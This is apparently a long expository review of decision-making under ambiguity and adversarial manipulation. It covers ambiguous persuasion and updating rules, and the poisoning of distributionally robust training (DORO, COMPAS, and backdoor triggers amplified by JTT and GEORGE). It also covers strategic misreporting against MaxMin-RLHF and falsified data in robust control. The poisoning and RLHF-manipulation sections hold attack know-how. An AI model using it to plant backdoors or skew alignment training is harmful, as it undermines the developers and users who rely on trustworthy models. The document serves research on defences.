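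This exception is rather mild as an attack, though. The investor also does better than under the best ordinary test, and a consistent receiver never ends up, by its own evaluation, worse off than with no message. The sender also needs two tests that both sides rank in the same order, which rules out any gain when the receiver has only two actions, such as acting or holding back. Suppose the receiver would overrule a test's advice to choose Safe if it knew that test was in use. Following that test must then be worth less to the receiver than always taking Risky, while following a test it trusts is worth at least as much. The receiver therefore ranks the untrusted test lower, and its caution leads it to give that test more weight, which works against the sender.

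So far the receiver has been sure of the initial odds, and only the message has been ambiguous. A working agent is often unsure of both. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, allows for a set of priors as well as a set of tests and finds that the original proof no longer works. The minimax theorem now produces a mixture of prior-and-test pairs. The weights on the tests can vary between states, so the mixture may not correspond to any test the sender could have announced. Cheng proves that a maximin sender still gains nothing when there are two states and two actions, which covers the running example, but leaves larger problems open. A May 2025 version of the persuasion paper had stated the result for ambiguous priors in general, but Cheng's August note supports only the narrower claim.

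### The price of consistency

If consistency closes most of the gap, the obvious remedy is to make cautious agents consistent, most simply through commitment. Cheng mentions contracts that the receiver signs before the message arrives, delegation to a third party, and an algorithm programmed in advance. All of these require the agent to know beforehand what messages it might get and what choices it will face.

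An agent that cannot commit to its plan in advance needs an update rule that makes it still choose to follow the plan later. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, characterise such rules for maximin agents. After an observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, and which ones it keeps depends on the decision it faces. With the coded light, it could keep only the prior under which the two codes are equally likely. The chance of the bad state then stays at 1/2, and the agent takes Risky. Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms that they describe as easy to implement.

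Another of Ellsberg's urns shows an odd feature of these rules. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A maximin agent would rather bet on red, which has a known 1/3 chance of winning, than on black. It would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which has a known 2/3 chance, than on "red or yellow". Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. A bet on "red or yellow" now wins exactly when a bet on red does, and a bet on "black or yellow" wins exactly when a bet on black does. Yet a consistent agent must favour red if it faced the first choice and black if it faced the second. Its view of the drawn ball depends on what it would have won had the ball been yellow. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents from AI safety research, relies on an update that has the same kind of dependence.

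In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting irrelevant sunk costs sway a decision or refusing free information. They also doubted that sets of priors should be called beliefs when there is no useful way to update them. In their view, people in Ellsberg's experiments misapply a heuristic that works well in ordinary life, where someone may be manipulating the odds.

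Marciano Siniscalchi replied in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that the supposed absurdities reflect a trade-off. Information has value even to an ambiguity-averse agent, but an agent that expects to depart from its plan also values commitment, which it may lose by looking at the information. In the running example, an agent that looks at the coded light and keeps to its best plan does as well as one that never looks, so the whole loss of 0.5 comes from a failure of commitment. Siniscalchi's account seems right about this case, and it makes refusing to look a sensible precaution for an agent that can do without the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's last point is also a weaker objection when there really is an adversary, because the heuristic suits that setting.

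An agent that can neither commit nor refuse may fall back on consistent planning, an idea that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. The agent predicts what it will do after each message and chooses the best plan among those it will carry out. This helps if the agent can still take precautions. In the running example, once the light is in view, the agent correctly predicts that it will take Safe.

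### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different repair in 2003, which keeps prior-by-prior updating but changes the ambiguity set. They call a set rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next observation with any members' updated beliefs after it always gives a prior that is also in the set. Prior-by-prior updating is dynamically consistent for such sets.

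For the coded light, the original set contains beliefs on which "on" means bad and beliefs on which "off" means bad. A rectangular set must also include the combination, on which the state is bad whether the light is on or off. Before looking, the agent must therefore allow that the bad state may be certain, although it started out knowing that the chance was 1/2. The worst case for Risky is now 0 both before and after the agent looks, so it plans to take Safe. This makes the agent consistent, but its choice is still the one the sender wanted. *Ambiguous Persuasion* describes work by Marieke Pahlke that makes receivers consistent in this way and finds that the sender keeps all its gains from ambiguity.

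Dynamic consistency alone is therefore not enough to protect the agent, which must stay consistent with the beliefs it held before the sender got involved. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) generalizes the connection by representing worst-case choice after an observation as an advance choice over an enlarged set of beliefs. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* notes a related drawback. An agent may have to adopt priors outside the information it was given, which in the terms used here means that making a set rectangular can enlarge it.

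Whether a set of beliefs is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, start with a two-player game in which the first player chooses left, right or out, and the second moves only if the first did not choose "out". The second player is nearly sure of "right" but allows a small probability ε for anything else. In advance, the worst case puts all of ε on "out", where the second player loses the whole payoff, so the best plan is the action that suits "right". When the second player's turn comes, "out" is no longer possible, and the worst case becomes "left". If ε is above 1/102, the second player now takes the planned action with a probability of only 1/102. A rectangular set fixes this. But when Aryal and Stauber add a third player who learns different things, a set of beliefs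 about the first player that is rectangular for the second player is not rectangular for the third, assuming the second and third players share those beliefs and think the other players act independently. An agent under attack therefore probably cannot build its set around a known schedule of observations if the adversary helps decide what it observes.

### Does the adversary move before or after the observation?

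Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, argue that the inconsistency is only apparent, because prior-by-prior updating and sticking to the advance plan are each the right strategy for a different game against a bookie. In both games, the bookie picks a distribution from the agent's set and gains whatever the agent loses.

In the first game, the bookie picks the distribution before anyone sees the observation, so the agent should follow the best plan it can make in advance. In the second, both sides see the observation before the bookie picks, so the agent should condition every distribution in its set on the observation and choose the action with the best worst case. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate the difference with an agent that must predict whether Y is 0 or 1, knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, and sees a signal that could be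 related to Y in any way. In the first game, the agent should always predict 1, and is wrong a third of the time. In the second, it should toss a fair coin whatever the signal, and is wrong half the time. Seeing the signal makes the agent worse off in the second game because the bookie sees it too and can make better use of it.

The sender of the coded light belongs in the first game, because a ball drawn from an urn settles the code before the light comes on and nobody can change it afterwards. An agent that updates prior by prior acts as if an opponent could wait for the light and then decide what it meant, so that the state would be bad whatever the light showed. No such opponent could exist in the running example, because the state is bad only half the time. The agent loses 0.5 by defending itself against a stronger adversary than the one it faces.

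Some adversaries do move second. A saboteur who watches the same gauge as the operator, and can damage the machine after the reading comes in, can make every reading precede a failure. Against this saboteur, "always Risky" would be a disaster, and the agent is right to take Safe. The best way to update therefore depends on whether the adversary moves second, which the agent may not know. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) expresses the first game's answer as a rule for statisticians. An update that is consistent with a minimax plan amounts to applying Bayes' rule to the least favourable prior, as though Nature had chosen irrevocably at the start.

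Grünwald and Halpern also give a condition under which an agent in the first game can ignore what it sees. It can do so if, for every assignment of probabilities to the state that it allows, its set contains a distribution with those same probabilities in which the observation is independent of the state. The coded light meets this condition because the code may have been chosen by a fair coin. Many injected observations would meet it too, because the agent can rarely rule out that someone made them up.

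### Overreaction and unlimited losses

Consistency protects an agent that faces choices it foresaw, but an adversary may wait until the agent has updated its beliefs and then offer it a choice it did not foresee. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies this case for an agent with a single prior. The agent privately observes a signal and updates, perhaps wrongly. A hostile principal, who knows how the agent updates but not which signal it saw, then offers it a menu of bets. The agent can decline them all and get 0.

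An agent that overreacts, moving further from its prior than Bayes' rule allows, can lose any amount. Suppose the bad state has probability 1/2, and a signal should move this to 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chances. The agent correctly moves to 1/3 after good news but moves to 0.9 after bad news. The principal offers a bet that wins 1 if the state is bad and loses 4 if it is good. After good news the agent declines. After bad news it accepts because it values the bet at 0.5, although the bet is worth −2/3 at the correct probability of 2/3. The agent therefore loses 1/3 on average across the two signals. If the principal multiplies the stakes by a thousand, the agent makes the same choices and loses about 333 on average.

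An agent that underreacts can't be exploited in this way. Suppose its estimate of the chance of the bad state moves only to 0.4 after good news and 0.6 after bad news, instead of 1/3 and 2/3. A bet that looks good at 0.6 but is bad at 2/3 must pay off in the good state, so the agent also takes it after good news, when it is worth more. For example, a bet worth 0.65 minus the chance of the bad state loses the agent about 0.02 after bad news and gains it about 0.32 after good news. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that the gains always cover the losses, and suggest that this may be why people so often underreact to evidence in simple experiments.

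When the model is extended to a set of priors, a maximin agent with nothing at stake accepts a bet only if the bet's lowest expected value across its set of beliefs is at least 0. If that set contains the correct belief, the bet's true expected value is also at least 0, so the principal makes no profit on average. This holds even under dilation, which looks like an extreme overreaction because the agent goes from even odds to treating the bad state as possibly certain. After seeing the coded light, the agent would refuse to bet either on the bad state or against it.

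A maximin agent that sells its coin-toss ticket for a cent can lose no more than the ticket's value, whatever stakes the adversary proposes, because only what the agent already holds is at risk. The adversary can, however, repeat the trick with the next ticket. Unlimited losses require displacement, meaning that the agent's set of priors leaves out the correct one. An agent is more likely to suffer them if it discards priors too quickly in response to evidence than if it keeps too many.

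### An attacker who announces nothing

In all these persuasion results, the receiver gets a good deal of help, because the sender announces the possible tests and the receiver knows that the true one is among them. An attacker who plants a false report or a misleading object announces nothing, so the agent has to make its own list of ways the observation might have come about.

The closest formal case is a sender that already knows which test will run and does not reveal it. Cheng and colleagues show that such a sender gains nothing from ambiguity against a consistent receiver. Whichever test the sender knows will run, it could have announced the best ordinary test instead, so in equilibrium it gets at least the Bayesian payoff. But the receiver's response is a best response to some average of the tests it considers possible, and the sender's payoff from that average cannot exceed the Bayesian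 payoff. The sender therefore cannot do better than Bayesian persuasion under one test without doing worse under another. This argument still assumes that the set of tests is public and that the receiver reasons correctly about why the sender chose that set.

The agent keeps part of its protection even if the attacker announces nothing. In the running example, it can always get 1.5 by ignoring messages and taking Risky, so its best advance plan must yield at least 1.5 on every reading in its set. It therefore takes Safe at most three quarters of the time, the same limit as for an agent that can refuse to listen. This limit holds whatever the attacker announces, knows or wants, as long as the attacker's real method is in the agent's set and the agent remains sure that the bad state has probability 1/2.

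Either condition can fail. The first fails if the agent has the wrong model of how signals arise. An agent that has never considered tampering, for example, may treat an alarm as perfectly reliable. An attacker can then keep it on Safe permanently by sounding the alarm every time, even if the agent is consistent. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a standard result that explains why. A consistent expected-utility agent behaves like a Bayesian with its own model of how signals arise, but consistency doesn't make that model correct. The second condition fails if the injected observation makes the agent doubt the initial odds. If the agent then allows that the chance of the bad state might be above 2/3, the best advance plan may itself be to take Safe.

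An agent could respond by putting every kind of tampering on its list. It would then meet Grünwald and Halpern's condition for ignoring what it sees, so it would ignore real warnings as well as false ones. In the running example, a reliable alarm is worth 2 to an agent that trusts it, so the attacker can leave the agent 0.5 worse off just by making it doubt the alarm.

Limiting the attacker's reach avoids this. Suppose the alarm works as intended except that, with some probability of at most ε, an attacker controls it, silencing it in the bad state and sounding it in the good one. An agent that obeys the alarm gets 2 when it works as intended and 0.5 when the attacker controls it, so the agent's worst case is 2 − 1.5ε. That is better than the 1.5 it would get by ignoring the alarm as long as ε is below 1/3, and in that range the consistent agent and the agent that updates prior by prior both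 obey. Above 1/3, the consistent agent ignores the alarm and gets 1.5, while the other continues to obey it until ε reaches 2/3, by which point its worst case has fallen to 1.

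## Can a few bad data points take over distributionally robust training?

A cautious agent can still benefit from an alarm that an attacker controls only rarely. The comparable assumption in machine learning is that an attacker can tamper with only a small share of the training data. The damage from that share depends on how much weight the learner gives it. Some forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), but not all, give a few bad points many times the influence they would have in ordinary training.

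### Averaging over the worst cases

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all the training data. A more cautious learner can minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. With 100 data points and α = 0.1, CVaR is the average of the ten largest losses.

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on each of 100 points, and an attacker replaces one of them with a point that has a loss of 21. The average loss over all the points rises from 1 to 1.2. The worst tenth now consists of the bad point and nine ordinary ones, so its average loss, the CVaR, rises from 1 to 3. The bad point therefore raises CVaR ten times as much as it raises the overall average.

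The factor of ten comes from the ambiguity set. CVaR is the worst-case average over all distributions that give each data point at most 1/α times its usual weight, so one point in 100 can count for a tenth of the total. A standard formula shows the same factor:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

Here ℓ is the loss, and the best η is the threshold that cuts off the worst fraction α. In the example, η is 1, the average excess above it is 0.2, and dividing this by α gives 2.

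The bad point also changes what the model learns. Suppose the model predicts a single number and its loss is the squared error. If 99 points equal 0 and the attacker sets the last one to 20, ordinary training predicts the mean, 0.2, while minimising the average loss over the worst tenth of the points gives a prediction of 2. If the attacker sets five of the 100 points to 20, ordinary training predicts 1, and minimising over the worst tenth gives 10, halfway to the attacker's value.

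People use CVaR despite this risk because it can protect groups that nobody has labelled. If a group makes up at least α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed CVaR_α. Protecting smaller groups requires a smaller α, which increases the amplification.

Another common choice, the χ² (chi-squared) set, limits the average squared change in the weights instead of capping each weight separately. A single point can therefore gain a lot of weight if the others change little. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a radius for this set that covers groups as small as a tenth of the data. At that radius, one point in 100 can carry about 91 percent of the total weight, and the attacker's point raises the worst-case loss from 1 to about 19, an amplification of roughly 90. This radius is larger than necessary, but even the smallest one that covers such groups amplifies the point about 31 times.

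In both cases the attacker enlarges the ambiguity set. The set still contains the honest distribution, since leaving out the bad point only requires slightly more weight on the other 99. The worst-case guarantee therefore still holds, but the learner now has to fit the attacker's point to get that guarantee.

### The COMPAS experiments

Several earlier papers had pointed out that DRO is sensitive to outliers. Zhai and colleagues found that DRO often did worse than ERM on real data and that its accuracy jumped up and down during training. To find out why, they removed outliers from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years, and then added new ones. The dataset had 5,049 training examples. They measured average accuracy and the lowest accuracy among four overlapping groups: white people, everyone else, men and women.

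The researchers trained a small neural network with ERM, with CVaR and with χ²-DRO. On the original data, both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. The researchers then trained an ERM model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated the process with a fresh model. After five rounds had removed 1,000 examples, both DRO methods were accurate and stable on the remaining 4,049. The researchers then randomly flipped 20 percent of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM lost only a little accuracy, while both DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

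The label flips are stronger evidence than the removal step, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed, whereas some of the 1,000 removed examples may have been correct records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict. But the flips don't closely match a real attack. An attacker could do more damage per flip by choosing which labels to change, but could rarely reach a fifth of the data.

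The damage to the original COMPAS models was also small once the researchers had chosen the best settings and stopping point. Ordinary training (ERM) reached 69.3 percent accuracy on average and 68.8 percent for the worst group. CVaR reached 68.5 and 68.2 percent, and χ²-DRO 67.9 and 67.3 percent. Still, both forms of DRO did slightly worse than ordinary training on the worst group, which DRO is meant to help.

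### Discarding the worst few percent

To remedy this, Zhai and colleagues propose DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), which discards a small share ε of the data before taking the worst case. At each training step, the learner computes the losses on a batch of examples, drops the share ε with the highest losses, and applies CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest. In the example with 100 points, dropping the worst 1 percent removes the attacker's point and brings the average loss over the worst tenth back to 1.

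The researchers tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets. The model had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and toxic online comments in CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
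| χ²-DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy every time, though some of the gains are within the margin of error. People use DRO because the extra weight that helps an attacker's points also helps a neglected group. In the CelebA column, CVaR raised the worst group's accuracy by more than 12 points even without DORO, although average accuracy fell from 95.0 to 82.8 percent.

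These results depended on a validation set with group labels, which the researchers used to choose the best version of each model. A learner that uses CVaR because it has no group labels would not have such a validation set, and none of the methods the researchers tried for choosing a model without group labels was satisfactory.

The learner also has to guess ε. If ε is smaller than the share of bad data, some bad data stays in, and if it is too large, the learner throws away useful examples. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked when ε was 0.5 percent and then fell. The smallest group made up only about 0.8 percent of that dataset, so guarding against an attacker who controls 1 percent of the data would mean discarding more examples than the group contains.

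Corrupted data also limits what any learner can achieve. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the fourth moment of the loss is bounded (so extreme losses are rare), corrupting a share ε of the data can raise even the best learner's CVaR by an amount on the order of ε^(3/4). For χ²-DRO, the corresponding increase is on the order of ε^(1/4). With ε at 1 percent, these are about 0.03 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors, which differ between the two. The model that exactly minimises the DORO objective matches these limits, but Li and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the training procedure finds that model.

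### Poison that looks like a minority

Discarding high-loss points works only if the learner can separate bad data from rare data. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on two methods that look for minority groups without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. GEORGE sorts the examples into clusters, then uses group DRO to minimise the loss of the worst-off cluster.

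In their main attack, the researchers added images with a small trigger pattern and a wrong label. These poisoned images made up 1 percent of the training data. A model that learns from them will misclassify any image that contains the trigger. In CelebA, JTT marked 99.9 percent of the poisoned images for extra copies. It marked 96.7 percent of the images of blond men, the smallest real group, and 9.8 percent of the images from the large groups.

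As a result, the trigger worked 97.7 percent of the time. When the researchers left the poisoned images in the data but prevented JTT from copying them, the trigger worked 0.3 percent of the time. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, JTT's copying raised the success rate from 0.5 to 20.4 percent.

GEORGE is a closer test of worst-case training because it uses group DRO. On Waterbirds, it amplified the poisoned images, which raised the attack's success rate from 0.4 to 15.8 percent and lowered the model's overall accuracy from 93.1 to 79.4 percent. The attack therefore also did harm on images without the trigger.

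Defences against poisoning made the opposite mistake and removed minority examples along with the poison. The researchers tried EPIC, which removes training examples that look isolated from the others in how they would change the model. On a tenth of CelebA, EPIC held the attack's success rate to 0.1 percent, but the worst group's accuracy was only 40.5 percent. When the researchers stopped EPIC from removing minority examples, that accuracy was 54.8 percent and the attack still succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time, so removing those examples had added almost no security in this test. The researchers also combined EPIC with the methods that protect minorities, but whenever the combination removed enough poison, it removed too much of the minority as well.

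A theorem about binary classification supports these results. Suppose a model gives the correct labels in its easiest group an average probability of 95 percent. If an attacker copies examples from that group and flips their labels, the model gives the new labels an average probability of only 5 percent. It might give the correct labels in a hard minority group 40 percent. The poisoned examples then have higher losses than the real minority, so a learner that amplifies every example above some loss will amplify the poisoned ones before the minority.

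Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is narrower than that name suggests. If the poison always has the highest loss, a learner could drop the examples with the highest losses and give more weight to those just below them, much as DORO does, but it would need a rough estimate of how much poison there was. The attacker could also respond by choosing less extreme examples, whose losses are closer to those of the minority.

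### Sets that move points and sets that reweight them

CVaR and χ²-DRO amplify outliers because their ambiguity sets contain reweighted versions of the data, as do many other sets based on f-divergences, which compare how much probability two distributions give to the same points. The ambiguity set in Wasserstein DRO instead contains versions of the data in which the points have moved a little. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

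For many linear models, the worst case over such a set has a simple form, on which Li and colleagues rely:

worst-case loss = average loss + ρζ‖w‖

Here ρ is the radius of the set, ζ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the model's output, and ‖w‖ measures the size of the model's weights w. The second term is a regulariser, which penalises large weights. Since this term does not depend on the data, each data point counts as much in the worst case as it does in the ordinary average. For a given model, a point with a loss of 21 among 99 points with a loss of 1 raises both by only 0.2.

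The formula requires a loss that grows at most linearly with the error, such as the absolute error. With squared error and this version of the Wasserstein distance, the worst case is infinite, because moving a tiny amount of probability far enough can raise the expected loss without limit.

*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) uses Wasserstein DRO to defend against poisoning. If a share β of the data is malicious, the distance between the honest distribution and the mixture is at most β times the distance between the honest and malicious distributions. If the radius of the ambiguity set covers this bound plus sampling error, the set will probably contain the honest distribution.

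This works best when bad points cannot lie very far from clean ones. If 1 percent of the data lies at a distance of 20, the radius needs to be about 0.2 plus the allowance for sampling error. At a distance of 2,000, the 0.2 becomes 20, and a learner using that radius would probably shrink its weights until the model was useless. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, draw the same contrast between attackers. An attacker who can change the data only by a Wasserstein distance of ε can move the mean by at most ε, while one who can replace a share ε of the points with anything can move the ordinary average as far as they like.

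Farokhi tested the defence on models that predicted wine quality, Boston house prices and incomes from the 1994 US census. The attacks replaced some examples' features with random noise or changed their labels. Once enough of the data was bad, the regularised models did better on clean test data than the unregularised ones. Without an attack, they did worse on the wine data, which is a usual drawback of cautious training. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined adversary.

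The defence also leaves the bad data in place. In simulations reported in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026), standard Wasserstein DRO barely improved as the sample grew, because its ambiguity set stayed centred on the contaminated data. A version that ignores a share of the data when measuring distance did reasonably well with few variables, but its advantage shrank as the number of variables grew. Its errors were largest for moderate outliers, which were large enough to do harm but too close to the clean data for the method to discard reliably. An attacker who knew the method could choose outliers of that size.

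### Corruption before the decision, shift after it

The outlier-robust version of Wasserstein DRO is meant to handle both poisoned training data and later changes in the environment with one ambiguity set. Li and colleagues argue that this can fail because, as the permitted change in the environment shrinks to zero, the method becomes a kind of CVaR whose worst case puts weight only on the 1 − ε share of points with the largest losses. The learner then ignores the points that fit best and keeps the outliers.

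Their own method treats corruption and shift as separate problems. Let P₀ be the honest distribution, before the attacker changes a share ε of the sample. The learner wants the model w that solves

min over w of max over Q within distance ρ of P₀ of E_Q[loss(w)]

The ambiguity set is centred on the honest distribution P₀ rather than on the corrupted data. The learner never sees P₀, but the formula for Wasserstein DRO splits the worst-case loss into the average loss under P₀ and a penalty that does not involve the data. The learner therefore only has to estimate that average loss from the corrupted sample, which is a familiar problem in robust statistics.

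At each step of training, the learner uses a weighted average of the input data to decide how to change the model. One extreme point could shift an ordinary average enough to change the model a lot, so Li and colleagues use a robust estimate of the mean instead. Such estimates work because, when honest data have limited variance, removing any small share of typical points barely moves their average. The learner does not need to identify exactly which points the attacker changed.

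They prove that when a fraction ε of the data is corrupted, the resulting model's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible one by at most order √ε. The bound also grows with the spread of the inputs, the steepness of the loss and the size of the best model's weights. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 at 1 percent corruption and 0.2 at 4 percent, so an attacker needs four times as many bad points to double it. The bound does not depend on the number of variables, but the learner needs more data when there are more of them.

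The method reduces to ordinary learning from corrupted data when the environment doesn't shift, and to standard DRO when no data is corrupted. Some earlier methods fail these two checks. But the proof covers only linear models with suitable losses, such as logistic regression, and only shifts in the inputs. It doesn't cover neural networks or the reweighting sets that people use to protect unlabelled minorities.

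That combination remains difficult. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses it for models that predict the time until an event such as death, and still describes ordinary DRO as inherently vulnerable to outliers. Bariletto and colleagues propose a cautious learner that filters out poorly fitting observations during training, which again raises the question of how to recognise a real minority. Zhai (2025), who was also first author on the DORO paper, concludes in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* that reweighting the data usually does not work as expected when the distribution shifts. If so, some learners are more exposed to attack for little benefit.

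An ambiguity set can also allow for outliers that appear after training, by mixing the reference distribution with a small share of any other distribution. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) makes such sets usable when the data have no natural limits. It also warns that people could misuse robust methods to justify overly conservative policies if they set the tolerance without validation or expertise. The same mistake would help an attacker who wants to stop a system from acting.

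### Claiming to be the worst off

Some learners take the worst case over groups of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a reward function to these comparisons, then train the model to produce answers that earn a high reward. If people disagree, a single reward function can neglect a minority's preferences.

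*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes a separate reward function for each group, with the model trained for whichever group gets the least:

max over π of { min over u of F_u(π) − β · KL(π, π₀) }

Here π is the model's policy, F_u(π) is the average reward it gives group u, and the last term penalises moving too far from the original model π₀. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyses a similar objective alongside one that maximises the average reward. Taking the minimum over groups is the same as taking it over every possible weighting of the groups, so this is again a maximin rule. But the worst case now depends on what the groups report, and they may have reasons to misreport.

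*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple example to prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, meaning that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The example has two people, whom we'll call Ana and Ben, and a model that must choose between two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true payoff | 1/2 | 3/4 |
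| Ana's reported payoff if she lies | 0 | 3/4 |
| Ben's payoff | 1/2 | 3/8 |

If both are honest, the model chooses A, because the lower of their two payoffs is 1/2 for A and 3/8 for B. Ana prefers B, so she pretends that A is worth nothing to her. The lower payoff for A now appears to be 0, so the model switches to B. Ana gains 1/4 and Ben loses 1/8.

The example assumes the model picks one answer. A model that could randomise would choose B with probability 4/7, and Ana would get about 0.64 instead of 0.75. She could push that probability closer to 1 by exaggerating how much she dislikes A, unless the system limited how extreme a report could be.

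Kleine Buening and colleagues show that people can also gain by lying to a method that maximises the average payoff. They prove that one person can bring that average almost to zero by claiming to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody. They do not prove the same for MaxMin-RLHF. Both cautious and averaging methods are therefore vulnerable to strategic reporting, though different lies work against each.

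Suppose ten people each value answer A at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine of them get nothing from answer B, while the tenth gets 1. If everyone reports honestly, the average rule and the maximin rule both choose A. If the tenth person instead claims that A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.01, a maximin model that can randomise will choose B about 99 percent of the time, because only B appears to give this person anything. The average rule still chooses A. It would do so even if the tenth person claimed 0 for A and the full 1 for B, since the reported totals would be 7.2 for A and 1 for B. Limiting the scale protects the average rule here, but one person can still steer the maximin rule by claiming to get almost nothing from either answer.

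In MaxMin-RLHF the tenth person would have to count as a separate group, which might take several people or several fake accounts. Once the system recognises the group, its size doesn't limit its influence, because the minimum ignores how many people each group contains. The lie also works only if the system accepts the group members' claims about how well off they are. Comparisons show how much better one answer is than another, but not how well off someone is overall, so the designers' assumptions about each group's scale affect how easily a group can look deprived.

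These examples were constructed and don't document anyone manipulating a deployed model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) groups MaxMin-RLHF with several methods that make the rule for combining preferences explicit, and says that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can have an average payoff k times worse than the best policy's, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more possible outcomes, a deterministic voting rule that nobody can manipulate must let one voter dictate the result. Randomising helps only a little, because the rule must then choose at random between letting a single voter decide and holding a vote restricted to two fixed options.

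One proposed compromise takes the median of people's preferences. The learner estimates how much each person values each feature of the answers, with a range of uncertainty around each estimate. It then takes the median value for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the worst-case estimation errors. Someone who already values a feature more than the median cannot raise the median by claiming to value it even more. If the model can adjust each feature independently, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes.

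This method still takes a worst case over estimation errors, but no longer over people, so a learner can be cautious without rewarding whoever claims to be worst off. But it also gives less protection to people who really are badly off, because a small group with unusual preferences has little effect on a median.

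## What can false data do to a robust controller?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions, as a thermostat or autopilot does. Many systems are too complicated to model from physical principles, so engineers increasingly use data-driven control, in which they design the controller from recordings of how the system behaved in a test. If someone has falsified the recordings, the controller may make the system unstable, or the engineers may be unable to find a controller they can show is safe.

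### Controlling every system that fits the data

Recordings contain noise, so many different models could fit them. In the set-membership approach to robust control, the designer assumes that the noise never exceeds some bound, but assumes nothing about how likely different amounts of noise are. The designer keeps every model that could explain the recordings with noise inside the bound, then looks for one controller that works for all of these models.

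This set is an ambiguity set, and the designer acts like a maximin agent with only two payoffs, safe and unsafe. If the noise stayed within the bound, the true system is in the set and the usual guarantee applies.

van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, worked this out for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input, plus noise. The set is

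Σ = {(A, B) : X₊ = A·X₋ + B·U + W for some noise W within the bound}

Here X₋ holds the recorded states, X₊ the states one step later and U the inputs. The matrices A and B describe a candidate system. The designer wants a linear feedback, which sets the input to a fixed multiple of the state. Under this feedback, a single measure of distance from rest must shrink at every step for every system in Σ. Under a mild condition on the data, van Waarde and colleagues give an exact test for whether such a feedback exists. If the test fails, the data are consistent with too many systems for any such feedback to exist.

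### A worked example

Suppose the state x is a single number, such as the distance of a machine part from its target. It changes according to

next x = a·x + u + w

where u is the controller's push and w is noise of at most 0.1 in either direction. The true value of a is 1.5, so without a controller any deviation grows by half at each step. Once the controller is running, x must stay between −1 and 1. The designer doesn't know a, and takes one reading in a test where the limit doesn't apply. The test starts at x = 1 with u = 0.

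If the noise happens to be zero, the next state is 1.5, and the designer concludes that a lies between 1.4 and 1.6. With the feedback u = −kx, the next state is (a − k)x + w, whose size is at most |a − k| + 0.1 when x is within the limit. Choosing k = 1.5 keeps this to at most 0.2 for every possible a, so u = −1.5x is safe. *Controller design for robust invariance from noisy data* (2020) treats the same problem with several state variables. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) extends the approach to noisy sensors, where the designer must further enlarge the set of possible systems to be sure it contains the true one.

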